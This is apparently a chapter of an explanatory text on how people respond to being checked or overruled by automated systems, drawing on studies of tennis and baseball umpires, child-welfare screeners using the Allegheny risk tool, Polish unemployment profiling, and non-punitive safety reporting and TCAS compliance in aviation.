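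In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how the prospect of being overturned by a machine changed umpires' calls in men's professional tennis. David Almog also ran the experiment in which an evaluator could see how often freelancers followed an AI. The November 2026 revision of the tennis paper uses more cautious statistics and omits a model of umpires' attention that was central to the 2024 version.

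### How a challenge worked

Hawk-Eye combines images from 6 to 10 cameras to work out where a ball landed. Its average error is 3.6 millimetres, and a tennis ball is about 67 millimetres wide. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if Hawk-Eye's result matched the umpire's call. A large screen showed the result, and the crowd sometimes clapped while waiting for it.

Each match had a crew of up to ten umpires, most of whom watched one line each. The chair umpire could overrule the others, but the data don't show when this happened, so the study measures how the whole crew performed.

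The researchers had data on 698 matches at 35 tournaments. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in all of them, but in 109 early matches, at seven tournaments, players could not yet challenge calls. The researchers don't know whether umpires were aware of the early recording, but television coverage already exposed some umpires' mistakes. The study is therefore a better test of immediate public correction than of record-keeping itself.

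The Hawk-Eye data did not include the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred them. If a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, an umpire must have treated it as in. If every ball landed in and the last player to hit one lost the point, an umpire must have called that ball out. They then used a separate list of challenges to recover the original calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. When they checked this method against videos of 43 matches, they found that it had linked about 5 per cent of the challenges to the wrong point.

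### More balls called in

Of the balls that landed within 20 millimetres of a line, umpires called 42.8 per cent in before players could challenge and 49.0 per cent in afterwards. The error rate on balls just outside the line rose by 8.5 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. The table shows the changes after the researchers adjusted for differences such as ball speed, the score and the round of the tournament.

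| Where the ball landed | Change in mistakes, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | +8.6 | 0.052 |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | −4.1 | 0.256 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | −7.7 | 0.028 |

The clearest evidence is that umpires' mistake rate on balls landing just outside the line rose by 14.5 points relative to the average change for the two groups of balls landing inside it (p = 0.034).

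Across all balls within 100 millimetres of a line, the mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant after the adjustments. The study therefore provides no evidence that umpires became careless because a machine could fix their errors, and only weak evidence that they became more accurate.

Nearly all the tournaments without challenges came first, so another change in officiating could have contributed to the shift. When Almog and colleagues looked at only the 17 of 35 tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.152).

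The 2024 version also reported that umpires' mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves landing within 20 millimetres of a line. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) suggests that umpires were already watching these lines as closely as they could, so closer attention couldn't offset the errors added by calling more balls in. Other shots can land almost anywhere, so umpires may have had more room to improve on them by paying closer attention.

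These figures describe the umpires' first calls. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that the final decisions, after any corrections, were far better than before Hawk-Eye.

### Why a wrong "out" call was worse

If an umpire wrongly called a ball "in" and the opponent successfully challenged the call, the opponent won the point. A wrong "out" call stopped a rally that should have continued, and nobody could restart it from the same position. The umpire then had to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, often while players and spectators complained.

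Umpires therefore moved towards the mistake that caused less trouble when Hawk-Eye exposed it. A wish to avoid being overturned can't explain this on its own. Among mistakes within 100 millimetres of a line, challenges corrected 33.8 per cent of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6 per cent of wrong "out" calls. An umpire who wanted as few reversals as possible should have called more balls out. If umpires cared only about reversals, calling more balls in would make sense only if they disliked the reversal of an "out" call at least

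33.8 ÷ 21.6 ≈ 1.6 times

as much as the reversal of an "in" call.

Similarly, even a log that recorded both kinds of mistake equally well could lead Dr Hall to order more scans if the hospital reacted more harshly to missed tumours than to unnecessary scans.

The 2024 version offers a hint that the likely reaction to being overruled influenced umpires. It compared top-ten players with lower-ranked opponents, because being overruled after a star's challenge might be more embarrassing. For the closest balls, the share called in rose by 4.3 percentage points when the top-ten player had hit the ball and by 2.2 points when the opponent had. Overall, it found no strong evidence that either group benefited more.

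### The attention model

The model in the 2024 version was meant to measure how much umpires disliked being overruled. In it, an umpire first chooses how closely to watch. Watching more closely gives a better idea of where the ball landed but takes more effort, which the model measures by how much the umpire's uncertainty falls. Dankelson (2021) describes research on more than 26,000 baseball games in which umpires seemed to save their attention for important moments, which supports the assumption that watching closely takes effort.

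The umpire then makes the call with the lower expected penalty, much like the judges in the Kentucky model of blame. The model assigns no penalty to a correct call and a penalty of 1 to a mistake that nobody challenges, the same as for every mistake before 2006. Its purpose is to estimate the unknown penalty for a mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns.

Almog and colleagues first used the matches without challenges to estimate how much effort attention took. If umpires made many mistakes despite a penalty of 1 for each, attention must have taken a lot of effort. They then assumed that attention took just as much effort after 2006, and calculated how large the penalty for an overturned mistake would have to be to explain the calls in matches with challenges.

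For balls within 100 millimetres of a line, having a wrong "out" call overturned was an estimated 1.37 times as bad for an umpire as making a mistake had been before challenges existed, hence the 37 per cent estimate. Having a wrong "in" call overturned was slightly less bad than a mistake before challenges, at 0.91 times, perhaps because umpires were glad that the right player got the point.

Players did not challenge every mistake. The model used challenge rates of 44.9 per cent for wrong "out" calls and 41.5 per cent for wrong "in" calls, so the average costs were

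wrong "out" call: 0.449 × 1.37 + 0.551 × 1 ≈ 1.17, and
wrong "in" call: 0.415 × 0.91 + 0.585 × 1 ≈ 0.96.

Before challenges, an umpire in this model called a ball out if it was more likely out than in. With the new costs, the umpire needs to be at least

1.17 ÷ (1.17 + 0.96) ≈ 55%

sure that it was out. For balls within 20 millimetres of a line, the model put the cost of an overturned "out" call at about 2, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 70 per cent.

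These estimates are fragile. The 2026 version reports that challenges corrected only 21.6 per cent of wrong "out" calls within 100 millimetres, less than half the 44.9 per cent used in the model. Changing only that input would raise the 37 per cent estimate to about 77 per cent. The model also can't separate the shame of being overruled from the trouble of ruling on a replay. The 37 per cent estimate therefore illustrates how review could change an umpire's priorities, but it is weak evidence of how much review did change them.

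### Learning from the replays

Umpires may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out. Before challenges, they called only 42.8 per cent of the closest balls in. If half of these balls really landed in, umpires called about

2 × 42.8 − 25.0 = 60.6%

of the balls just inside the line in, and so were wrong about 39 per cent of them. They were wrong about only 25 per cent of those just outside. With challenges, the same calculation gives error rates of about 35 per cent inside and 34 per cent outside. An umpire who was trying to correct a bias, and did not care about embarrassment at all, might have ended up in the same place. Because the attention model assumes that umpires' eyesight and effort worked as before, it would mistake this kind of learning for a dislike of being overruled.

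In the 2024 version, the shift took more than a year to appear fully, which is consistent with learning. But umpires may also have needed time to find out how unpleasant a disputed replay could be.

Other explanations have less support. A leading official told the researchers that umpires had not been instructed to call more balls in. The researchers also found no evidence that the ATP Tour, the main men's circuit, punished umpires for calls that led to replays. Career concerns could still have played a part, since umpires who perform well get to work in the later rounds.

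Umpires' reactions within a match offer more direct evidence. The crew called more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and fewer in after it overturned an "in" call. The response to each overturned "out" call was 8.9 points larger (p = 0.032), which may reflect the awkward ruling, or may mean that umpires biased towards "out" had more to learn from those reversals.

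Part of this pattern could arise even if umpires did not react to overturned calls, because each match had fewer than five balls within 20 millimetres of a line. If an umpire tossed a coin for every close ball and Hawk-Eye overturned a wrong "out" call on the first, the umpire would still call about half of the remaining close balls in. This would look like a shift towards "in" because the first call was out.

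Comparing overturned calls with calls that Hawk-Eye upheld partly solves this problem, because an upheld "out" call also lowers the share of earlier balls called in. The share of balls called in rose 11.5 points more after an overturned "out" call than after an upheld one (p = 0.004). Umpires therefore probably did react to the reversals, but the comparison can't show whether they felt embarrassed or better informed.

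Researchers can no longer repeat the study on the men's tour, which replaced its line judges with automatic calls on every ball in 2025.

### Baseball umpires graded on every pitch

Baseball comes closer than tennis to having a decision log that a manager reads. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it crossed the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Major League Baseball uses tracking data to grade these calls. The grades can affect who umpires the most important games and who keeps their job, according to OutKick's *Unbeknownst To Teams, MLB Quietly Changed The Strike Zone, With Massive Results*.

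From 2001 to 2008, Major League Baseball had a tracking system called QuesTec in some ballparks but not in others. Bradbury (2019), in *Monitoring and Employee Shirking*, compared the two groups of ballparks and found that monitoring made some difference, but that umpires mostly followed the league's instructions even without it. Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found that umpires improved as monitoring technology did, and again when the league added training and faster feedback. Younger umpires gained more from the training and feedback. This suggests that some of the benefit of a tracking system comes from what people learn from it.

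Monitoring may also reduce bias. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007) found that baseball umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but only when scrutiny was low: in ballparks without computer monitoring, at poorly attended games and on pitches that could not end the batter's turn. However, *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* reports mixed results that depend on the data and methods used.

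A change in the grading rules before the 2025 season offers a clearer example of umpires adapting to what the league measured. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* reports that the change was part of a new labour agreement with the umpires' union. The league previously forgave strikes called on pitches up to two inches outside the zone. The league now forgives mistakes up to three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge, according to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2*.

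| Mistake | Before 2025 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike called on a pitch 1.5 inches outside the zone | Forgiven | Counts as an error |
| Strike called on a pitch 0.5 inches outside | Forgiven | Forgiven |
| Ball called on a pitch 0.5 inches inside | Counts as an error | Forgiven |
| Ball called on a pitch 1.5 inches inside | Counts as an error | Counts as an error |

Both differences made it safer for umpires to call a ball. In the first weeks of the 2025 season, they called strikes on 42.7 per cent of pitches near the edge of the strike zone, the lowest share on record, even though the share of those pitches that were actually in the zone was the highest in ten years.

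Over the whole season, umpires called a record 92.83 per cent of pitches correctly, up from 92.53 per cent in 2024. But FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* found that their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 points. Because 68 per cent of their calls were on pitches outside the zone, accuracy there must have risen by about

(0.30 + 0.32 × 1.7) ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.2 points.

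Baseball umpires improved their overall score while missing more strikes. The new rules may not explain all of this, because accuracy inside the zone had already fallen in each of the three previous seasons, though the drop in 2025 was by far the largest. The tennis umpires also traded one kind of error for another, but the change in baseball followed a new scoring rule and did not depend on players stopping the game to contest a call.

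### Baseball adds public challenges

In 2026, the league also let batters, pitchers and catchers challenge calls, with the tracking system's result shown publicly. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges, 53.6 per cent of which succeeded.

Umpires called a smaller strike zone than earlier trends had predicted. The share of pitches just outside the zone that they wrongly called strikes fell by 33 to 51 per cent from the 2015 to 2025 average, depending on the type of pitch. The share of pitches just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls mostly stayed the same. Umpires had moved the edge of the zone they called, but they applied it no more consistently than the earlier trend predicted.

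Fear of being overturned probably doesn't explain this change. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding team challenged about 31 to 65 per cent of wrongly called balls, while batters challenged only 19 to 30 per cent of wrongly called strikes. An umpire trying to avoid public reversals should therefore have called more strikes, but umpires called fewer. The league also redefined the strike zone that year, soon after tightening its grading. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition but caution that they can't fully separate its effect from that of the challenges.

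Single reversals affected later calls. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game than after an upheld call (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could have been chance. By the start of the umpire's next game, the researchers detected neither effect, though they could not rule out small ones. The shift among tennis umpires grew over many months, so it was probably more than short-lived reactions to individual reversals.

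## Child-welfare screeners and the pressure to agree with a risk score

Hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see an algorithm's risk score before they recommend whether to investigate a family, whereas tennis umpires made their calls before Hawk-Eye's answer appeared. Some screeners believe the county watches how often staff go against the score. Researchers have analysed the staff's decisions and asked them about pressure, so we can compare what they did with what they said.

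### From a phone call to a decision

The county has used the algorithm, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016. When a teacher or relative calls to report suspected abuse or neglect, a screener questions the caller, looks up the family in public records and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The screener then recommends for or against an investigation, and a supervisor who sees both the recommendation and the score makes the final decision (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*).

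*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the tool's first version predicted two things about each child: whether someone would report the child again, and whether the county would remove the child from home. Staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor approved, but they had to write down a reason. Other scores did not trigger this extra step.

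The county later added a similar rule for low scores. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services describes a "low-risk" label for reports with a score of 12 or less in which every child is at least seven. The software now preselects "investigate" for the highest scores and "don't investigate" for reports labeled low-risk. The department says supervisors can override both defaults "and do so regularly".

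### Wrong scores that staff did not follow

After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been sending the tool false zeros, so some information about families was missing from their scores. Staff could still see the correct information in the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the original scores were the same or close, but some were badly wrong.

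This gave the researchers a test that would have been unethical to set up on purpose. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out those that staff had to investigate by law, such as reports of sexual abuse.

| Score on the screen | Recalculated score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | All such reports | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory | Too low for the label | 57% |
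| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Same as shown or lower | About 30% |

Staff closed a third of the reports labelled mandatory, even though closing one required approval. Their decisions also matched the recalculated scores, which they had never seen, better than the scores on the screen. If they had followed the screen only some of the time, without noticing which scores were wrong, they would have followed right and wrong scores at about the same rate. The average investigation rate of 66 per cent includes the wrongly labelled reports, so the rate for correctly labelled ones must have been higher.

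Investigators' findings also suggest that many of the staff's doubts were justified. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15 per cent of the others.

The study is evidence against blanket conformity, but staff may still have conformed in some cases. They investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled reports, and nobody knows what share they would have investigated without the label. If that share is 45 per cent, the rate for all reports, the label added 12 unnecessary investigations per 100 wrongly labelled reports. Staff were also worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

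The tool influenced decisions. Among reports whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards, while the share for all reports stayed at about 45 per cent. The score may have given screeners useful information, put pressure on them to agree, or both.

Part of the apparent skill could also be an artefact, because the recalculated scores used later records. For example, an investigation might have changed who was recorded as the suspected abuser, and that change could have raised the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter much less than the fault.

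They also suggest that staff caught errors because they had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they wonder whether newer colleagues would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of hotline screening, found that the decisions of less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions without the tool. This could be because newcomers are less able to spot a wrong score or because they are more afraid to contradict it, and the finding is consistent with both.

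### Families the tool alone would have investigated

Staff also disagreed with the tool often enough to change which families the county investigated. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high-risk score (15 or more).

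| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool rated 67.9 per cent of the Black children as high risk, but staff investigated only 50.2 per cent of all the Black children. Staff must therefore have declined to investigate at least 17.7 in every 100 Black children despite a high score. For white children, the minimum was 6.9 in every 100. These figures suggest that staff did not simply follow the tool's recommendations.

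The smaller racial gap does not prove that staff made better decisions. The researchers first reported that the tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff. After the county sent them corrected data, staff were 2 points more accurate, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. They had measured accuracy by the events the tool predicts, such as removal from home, and the staff they interviewed did not accept these as the right test of a screening decision.

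### What staff said about pressure

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, after the county had used the tool for nearly five years. Several felt pressure not to disagree with the score "too often".

Workers described pressure from monthly meetings where the county's analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the mandatory label. Some had attended these meetings and others had only heard about them. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable override rate in mind, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that "someone's watching to make sure" that staff investigate most of these reports.

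Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment, which is conformity rather than automation bias. One described reports in which the allegation was minor but the family's history produced a high score. When a screener asked whether they had to send such a report for investigation, this person discussed it with them because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

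Staff said they agreed with the score partly out of fear, but sometimes also to avoid writing the reason required for an override, which they found tedious. The tool's designers had required written reasons both to make staff reflect and to get feedback on the tool. One supervisor complained of rarely getting any acknowledgement, and others said the replies they received explained why the score was right after all. Some gave up commenting. Staff also told the researchers that they now discussed the tool's mistakes with colleagues less often, and believed they disagreed with it less than they used to.

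One supervisor also faced pressure to disagree with the tool. The caseworkers who investigate reports complained to the supervisor about being sent to families for no good reason, and these complaints were hard to answer because caseworkers don't see the score. During the observations, the supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the work.

### Reported pressure and actual decisions

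Some staff said in interviews that they felt watched and that this affected their decisions, but the interviews can't show how often this happened. Kawakami and colleagues do not say how many of the 13 people reported agreeing against their own judgment, and nobody has compared override rates with and without the monthly meetings.

The researchers did see one screener switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. The same screener had told them that the score had never changed their recommendation. "I have to recommend it", the screener explained, although the score was too low for the mandatory label. People may therefore underestimate the tool's influence on them, in which case a survey asking about it would miss some of the effect. The screener seems to have felt obliged to follow the score, but one case can't show whether this came from fear of the analytics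 team, respect for the score or a misunderstanding of the rules.

The reports of pressure are consistent with the evidence that staff rejected wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data end in 2017, and staff may have become more cautious before the interviews. Staff might also have done both in the same period, overriding the most obvious errors but giving in when the evidence was less clear. An override is easier to defend when, for example, the father who raised the family's score turns out to be in jail.

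Pressure to agree also matters only when staff can tell which decision would agree with the score. Screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they mostly ignored mid-range scores because they couldn't tell what to do with them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same habit in transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but not to middling ones.

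Some disagreement may never appear as an override. Screeners enter the type of allegation, one of the few inputs they can influence. One participant preferred not to "go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise the score unfairly. If such a choice keeps a report below the mandatory threshold, the log shows no disagreement, even though the screener has in effect corrected the tool's score.

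### Poland's unemployed

In a much more extreme case, public employment offices in Poland began using a computer program in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. About a third were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most of that help, and they could not appeal. The counsellors who interviewed them could change the program's result.

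Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report official figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed at least one. Both figures can be true because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people, and 0.58 per cent of 234 profiles is one or two.

Counsellors had to justify a change by typing a reason into the software, which recorded the change and displayed a highlighted warning that it registered all changes. The labour ministry could check them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think this requirement was one reason for the low rate of changes, because writing took time and the ministry might question the result. They did not measure how much either factor mattered.

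Time pressure is a plausible explanation. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, so spending one minute typing a reason would have made it about a fifth longer. Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions data showed that extra typing alone can discourage corrections.

Fear may also have discouraged counsellors from disagreeing. When they disagreed, a warning reminded them that they were leaving a record, but they got no similar reminder when they agreed. The same prompt also demanded the extra work, so the low rate of disagreement can't show whether fear or the work put them off.

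Counsellors may also have agreed with most of the profiles, or cared little about them. Employment offices had too little money to help everyone who qualified, so moving someone to a better profile did not guarantee them a place on a programme.

A less obvious explanation is that counsellors used their judgment before the computer produced a result. The program used 24 answers. It filled in eight from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists that the unemployed person did not see. For example, the list of reasons why someone had difficulty finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose only problem was having no address. A counsellor who wanted a particular profile could try to get it through such choices, without overriding the computer. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ruled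 against it in 2016, so some counsellors would have had to guess which answers helped.

Requiring a recorded, written justification does not always suppress overrides. Staff in Allegheny County faced a requirement similar to the Polish one, yet they closed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory. The two override rates are not directly comparable, because the Allegheny figure covers only reports with the highest scores, where an override means refusing to investigate, while the Polish figure covers every profile, including those that nobody had reason to question. Allegheny screeners could also compare the score with the caller's story and the family's records, whereas the Polish result came largely from answers that the counsellor had just entered.

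*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish program, argues that earlier research on human oversight focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. A counsellor with five minutes per person might follow a computer's result for reasons other than trust.

### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Suppose that three offices each handle 1,000 cases, and that staff in each override the computer 20 times. The numbers are invented.

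| | Computer's errors | Errors staff corrected | Correct results staff overrode | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive staff | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Poor tool, frightened staff | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Good tool, careless overrides | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% |

A manager who sees only the last column can't tell these offices apart. Checking whether the overrides were right would identify the careless office, but the other two would still look identical, because all 20 overrides in each were correct. To distinguish them, the manager would also have to check a random sample of cases in which staff agreed with the computer. A sample of 100 would contain about 18 errors in the office with frightened staff, where 180 of the 980 agreements were wrong, and none in the office with the good tool.

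Even that check would not prove that staff were frightened, since they might have been rushed or inattentive. Confidential judgments would help here too, if researchers collected one before staff saw the computer's result and another afterwards. Someone who privately disagrees both times but records agreement is hiding a doubt, while someone who disagrees at first and then sincerely agrees has been persuaded, rightly or wrongly. Someone whose confidential judgments both match a wrong result has not noticed the error.

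The Polish ministry could have tested whether fear or lack of time discouraged overrides by giving some randomly chosen offices longer interviews and telling others that nobody outside the research team would see who had changed a profile. Counsellors in both groups would still have typed their reasons. Lack of time would be the more likely cause if overrides rose only with longer interviews, and fear if they rose only with anonymity. The researchers would also need to compare the answers that counsellors entered, in case some counsellors were now overriding profiles where they would previously have adjusted answers during the interview.

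High override rates are no easier to interpret than low ones, because many of the American judges who overrode a bail algorithm did no better than chance when they overrode it.

Wrong results are also unusually hard to identify in child welfare, because the tool predicts removal from home within two years, while most screeners are trying to judge whether a child is safe now. A screener can agree that a teenager with a long family history faces a high risk of removal and still see no reason to investigate a report of truancy, in which case the score and the override would both be correct.

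Later events are also a poor guide to whether a decision was right, because the decision affects them. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that only the county can remove children, so its involvement makes removal more likely. If staff investigate a family because of a high score and the county later removes a child, the score looks right. An override also looks right if nobody looks at the family again. A fairer test would be to have experienced screeners judge a random sample of past reports without seeing the score, the decision or what happened next. This would show how often staff had recorded a decision their peers would not have made, though not whether each child was safe.

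## Non-punitive review of disagreements in aviation and radiology

Some child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County feared being accused of not using the risk tool, and some gave up writing comments about its mistakes. Aviation regulators once had a similar problem with pilots, who knew about dangerous mistakes that nobody else had seen but could lose their licences by reporting them. So the regulators promised not to punish most honest mistakes that people reported. Radiology departments have since tried a similar approach to disagreements between colleagues.

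### What just culture protects

People in aviation call this approach "just culture". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which covers safety reports in civil aviation, defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

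A person loses protection only for wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The second requires that they seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility, in a way that caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

Many organisations also recognise a middle category, risky conduct, in which someone takes a shortcut that has come to seem normal. The three invented cases below show how a hospital might respond when Dr Hall has dismissed a correct AI warning.

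| What Hall did | Category | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the film but mistook a tumour for a blood vessel | Honest error | Support Hall and share the case |
| Glanced at the film, as everyone in the department does on busy days | Risky conduct | Coach Hall and reduce the workload |
| Dismissed fifty warnings without opening the films, to leave early | Gross negligence | Disciplinary action |

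The log could show the same override in all three cases, and the patient could suffer the same harm. The category depends on how Hall behaved, which helps protect Hall from a reviewer who judges the decision only by its result. To choose the category, reviewers often ask whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same in that situation.

The EU regulation leaves much of this judgment to employers. They must consult staff representatives and write internal rules on how they will apply just culture. Each country must also appoint a body that staff can complain to if an employer fails to do so.

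### Who learns the pilot's name

In the United States, a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system so that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not learn who sent a report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy, but it passes on reports about accidents or crimes with the names included.

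The FAA may still learn about the mistake in another way, such as from an air traffic controller. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was accidental
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

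This promise does not cover accidents, when a pilot may need protection most. A hospital that copied it exactly would protect Hall if Hall missed a tumour and a colleague caught it in time, but not if the missed tumour killed the patient.

Flight-data monitoring uses software to check recordings from ordinary flights for events such as an unusually fast descent, so it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a mistake. In the voluntary American version, described in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), the airline removes details that identify the crew from the data its analysts see. Only a "gatekeeper", normally a pilot chosen by the pilots' association, can link an event to a crew, and only for a limited time. The airline needs the gatekeeper's agreement before anyone contacts the pilot, and the gatekeeper usually makes the contact.

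The conversation can supply information that the recording lacks. For instance, a plane that appears to drift off its approach path may have been switching to a parallel runway. Similarly, a decision log can record that Hall dismissed a warning without recording what Hall knew about the patient.

In Britain, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* says that airline managers and crew representatives should sign a document on how they will protect crews' identities. Any retraining should be constructive and non-punitive. The document should also specify when the airline may lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Under the second exception, even a conscientious pilot can lose anonymity by repeatedly making the same dangerous mistake.

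The EU regulation requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report certain dangerous events within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, even if a colleague wrote it, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Governments may not start proceedings over accidental violations that they know about only through these reports, although national criminal law takes precedence.

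Employers must also regularly tell staff what they have learned from the reports and what they have done about it. Similar feedback might have encouraged the screeners in Allegheny County to keep commenting.

### When a pilot should obey the machine

The closest parallel in aviation to disagreeing with an AI is ignoring an instruction from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses fixed rules. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide from the airlines' trade association (IATA) and Europe's air traffic organisation (EUROCONTROL), explains that TCAS first warns the crew about a nearby aircraft. If there is a risk of collision, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb or descend. The pilot should respond within five seconds. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, explains that if both aircraft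 have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, the planes' automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two planes died. International rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority.

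Pilots must now follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the plane. For example, a warning that the plane is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority over the advisory. Controllers should not try to change the path of a plane that is responding to an advisory.

TCAS can be wrong in theory, but a pilot has only seconds to act, and the other plane's crew is relying on that pilot to follow the advisory. Seeing another plane doesn't justify ignoring the advisory, because TCAS may be reacting to a different one.

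Pilots often fail to respond correctly to advisories. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) describes a EUROCONTROL study that used radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories. In 58 per cent of cases, they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of responses were still incorrect.

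These figures don't mean that most pilots chose to disobey. The study looked at advisories lasting at least eight seconds, and a pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react has only three left by then. At the expected acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the plane's vertical speed can change by only

0.25 × 9.8 × 3 ≈ 7.4 metres per second.

A plane descending at 10 metres per second when TCAS issued a climb command would still be descending at 2.6 metres per second even if the pilot responded exactly as expected. The researchers therefore added a second, more lenient method that credits pilots for a large change in the right direction.

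Pilots reported much better compliance than the radar study found. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, reported in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots said they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories and had responded in the opposite direction to 6 per cent. Some may not have known that their response was too slow or too weak, and others may have forgotten their mistakes or not wanted to admit them. The survey and the radar study also covered different flights and used different definitions.

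The radar study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, did not examine why pilots didn't follow advisories, but the survey asked for their reasons. The main reason, given for 45 per cent of the advisories not followed, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. An airline therefore needs both recordings and crew accounts, because a recording can reveal an incorrect response that the crew didn't notice, and the crew can explain why it happened.

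Airlines can combine the two through flight-data monitoring. IATA and EUROCONTROL's guide includes checks on whether the crew filed a report and whether their response met the company's limits for timing and performance. Under British rules, the crew should submit a late report if monitoring reveals a serious event they didn't report. IATA recommends addressing shortcomings through training and awareness campaigns.

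Non-punitive review has not solved the problem. The rules quoted by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, have required flight-data monitoring on large aeroplanes to be non-punitive since at least 2014, and the radar study came several years later. But the study did not compare airlines that punish pilots with airlines that don't, so it can't show whether punishment would have improved or worsened pilots' responses. It also included business and military aircraft.

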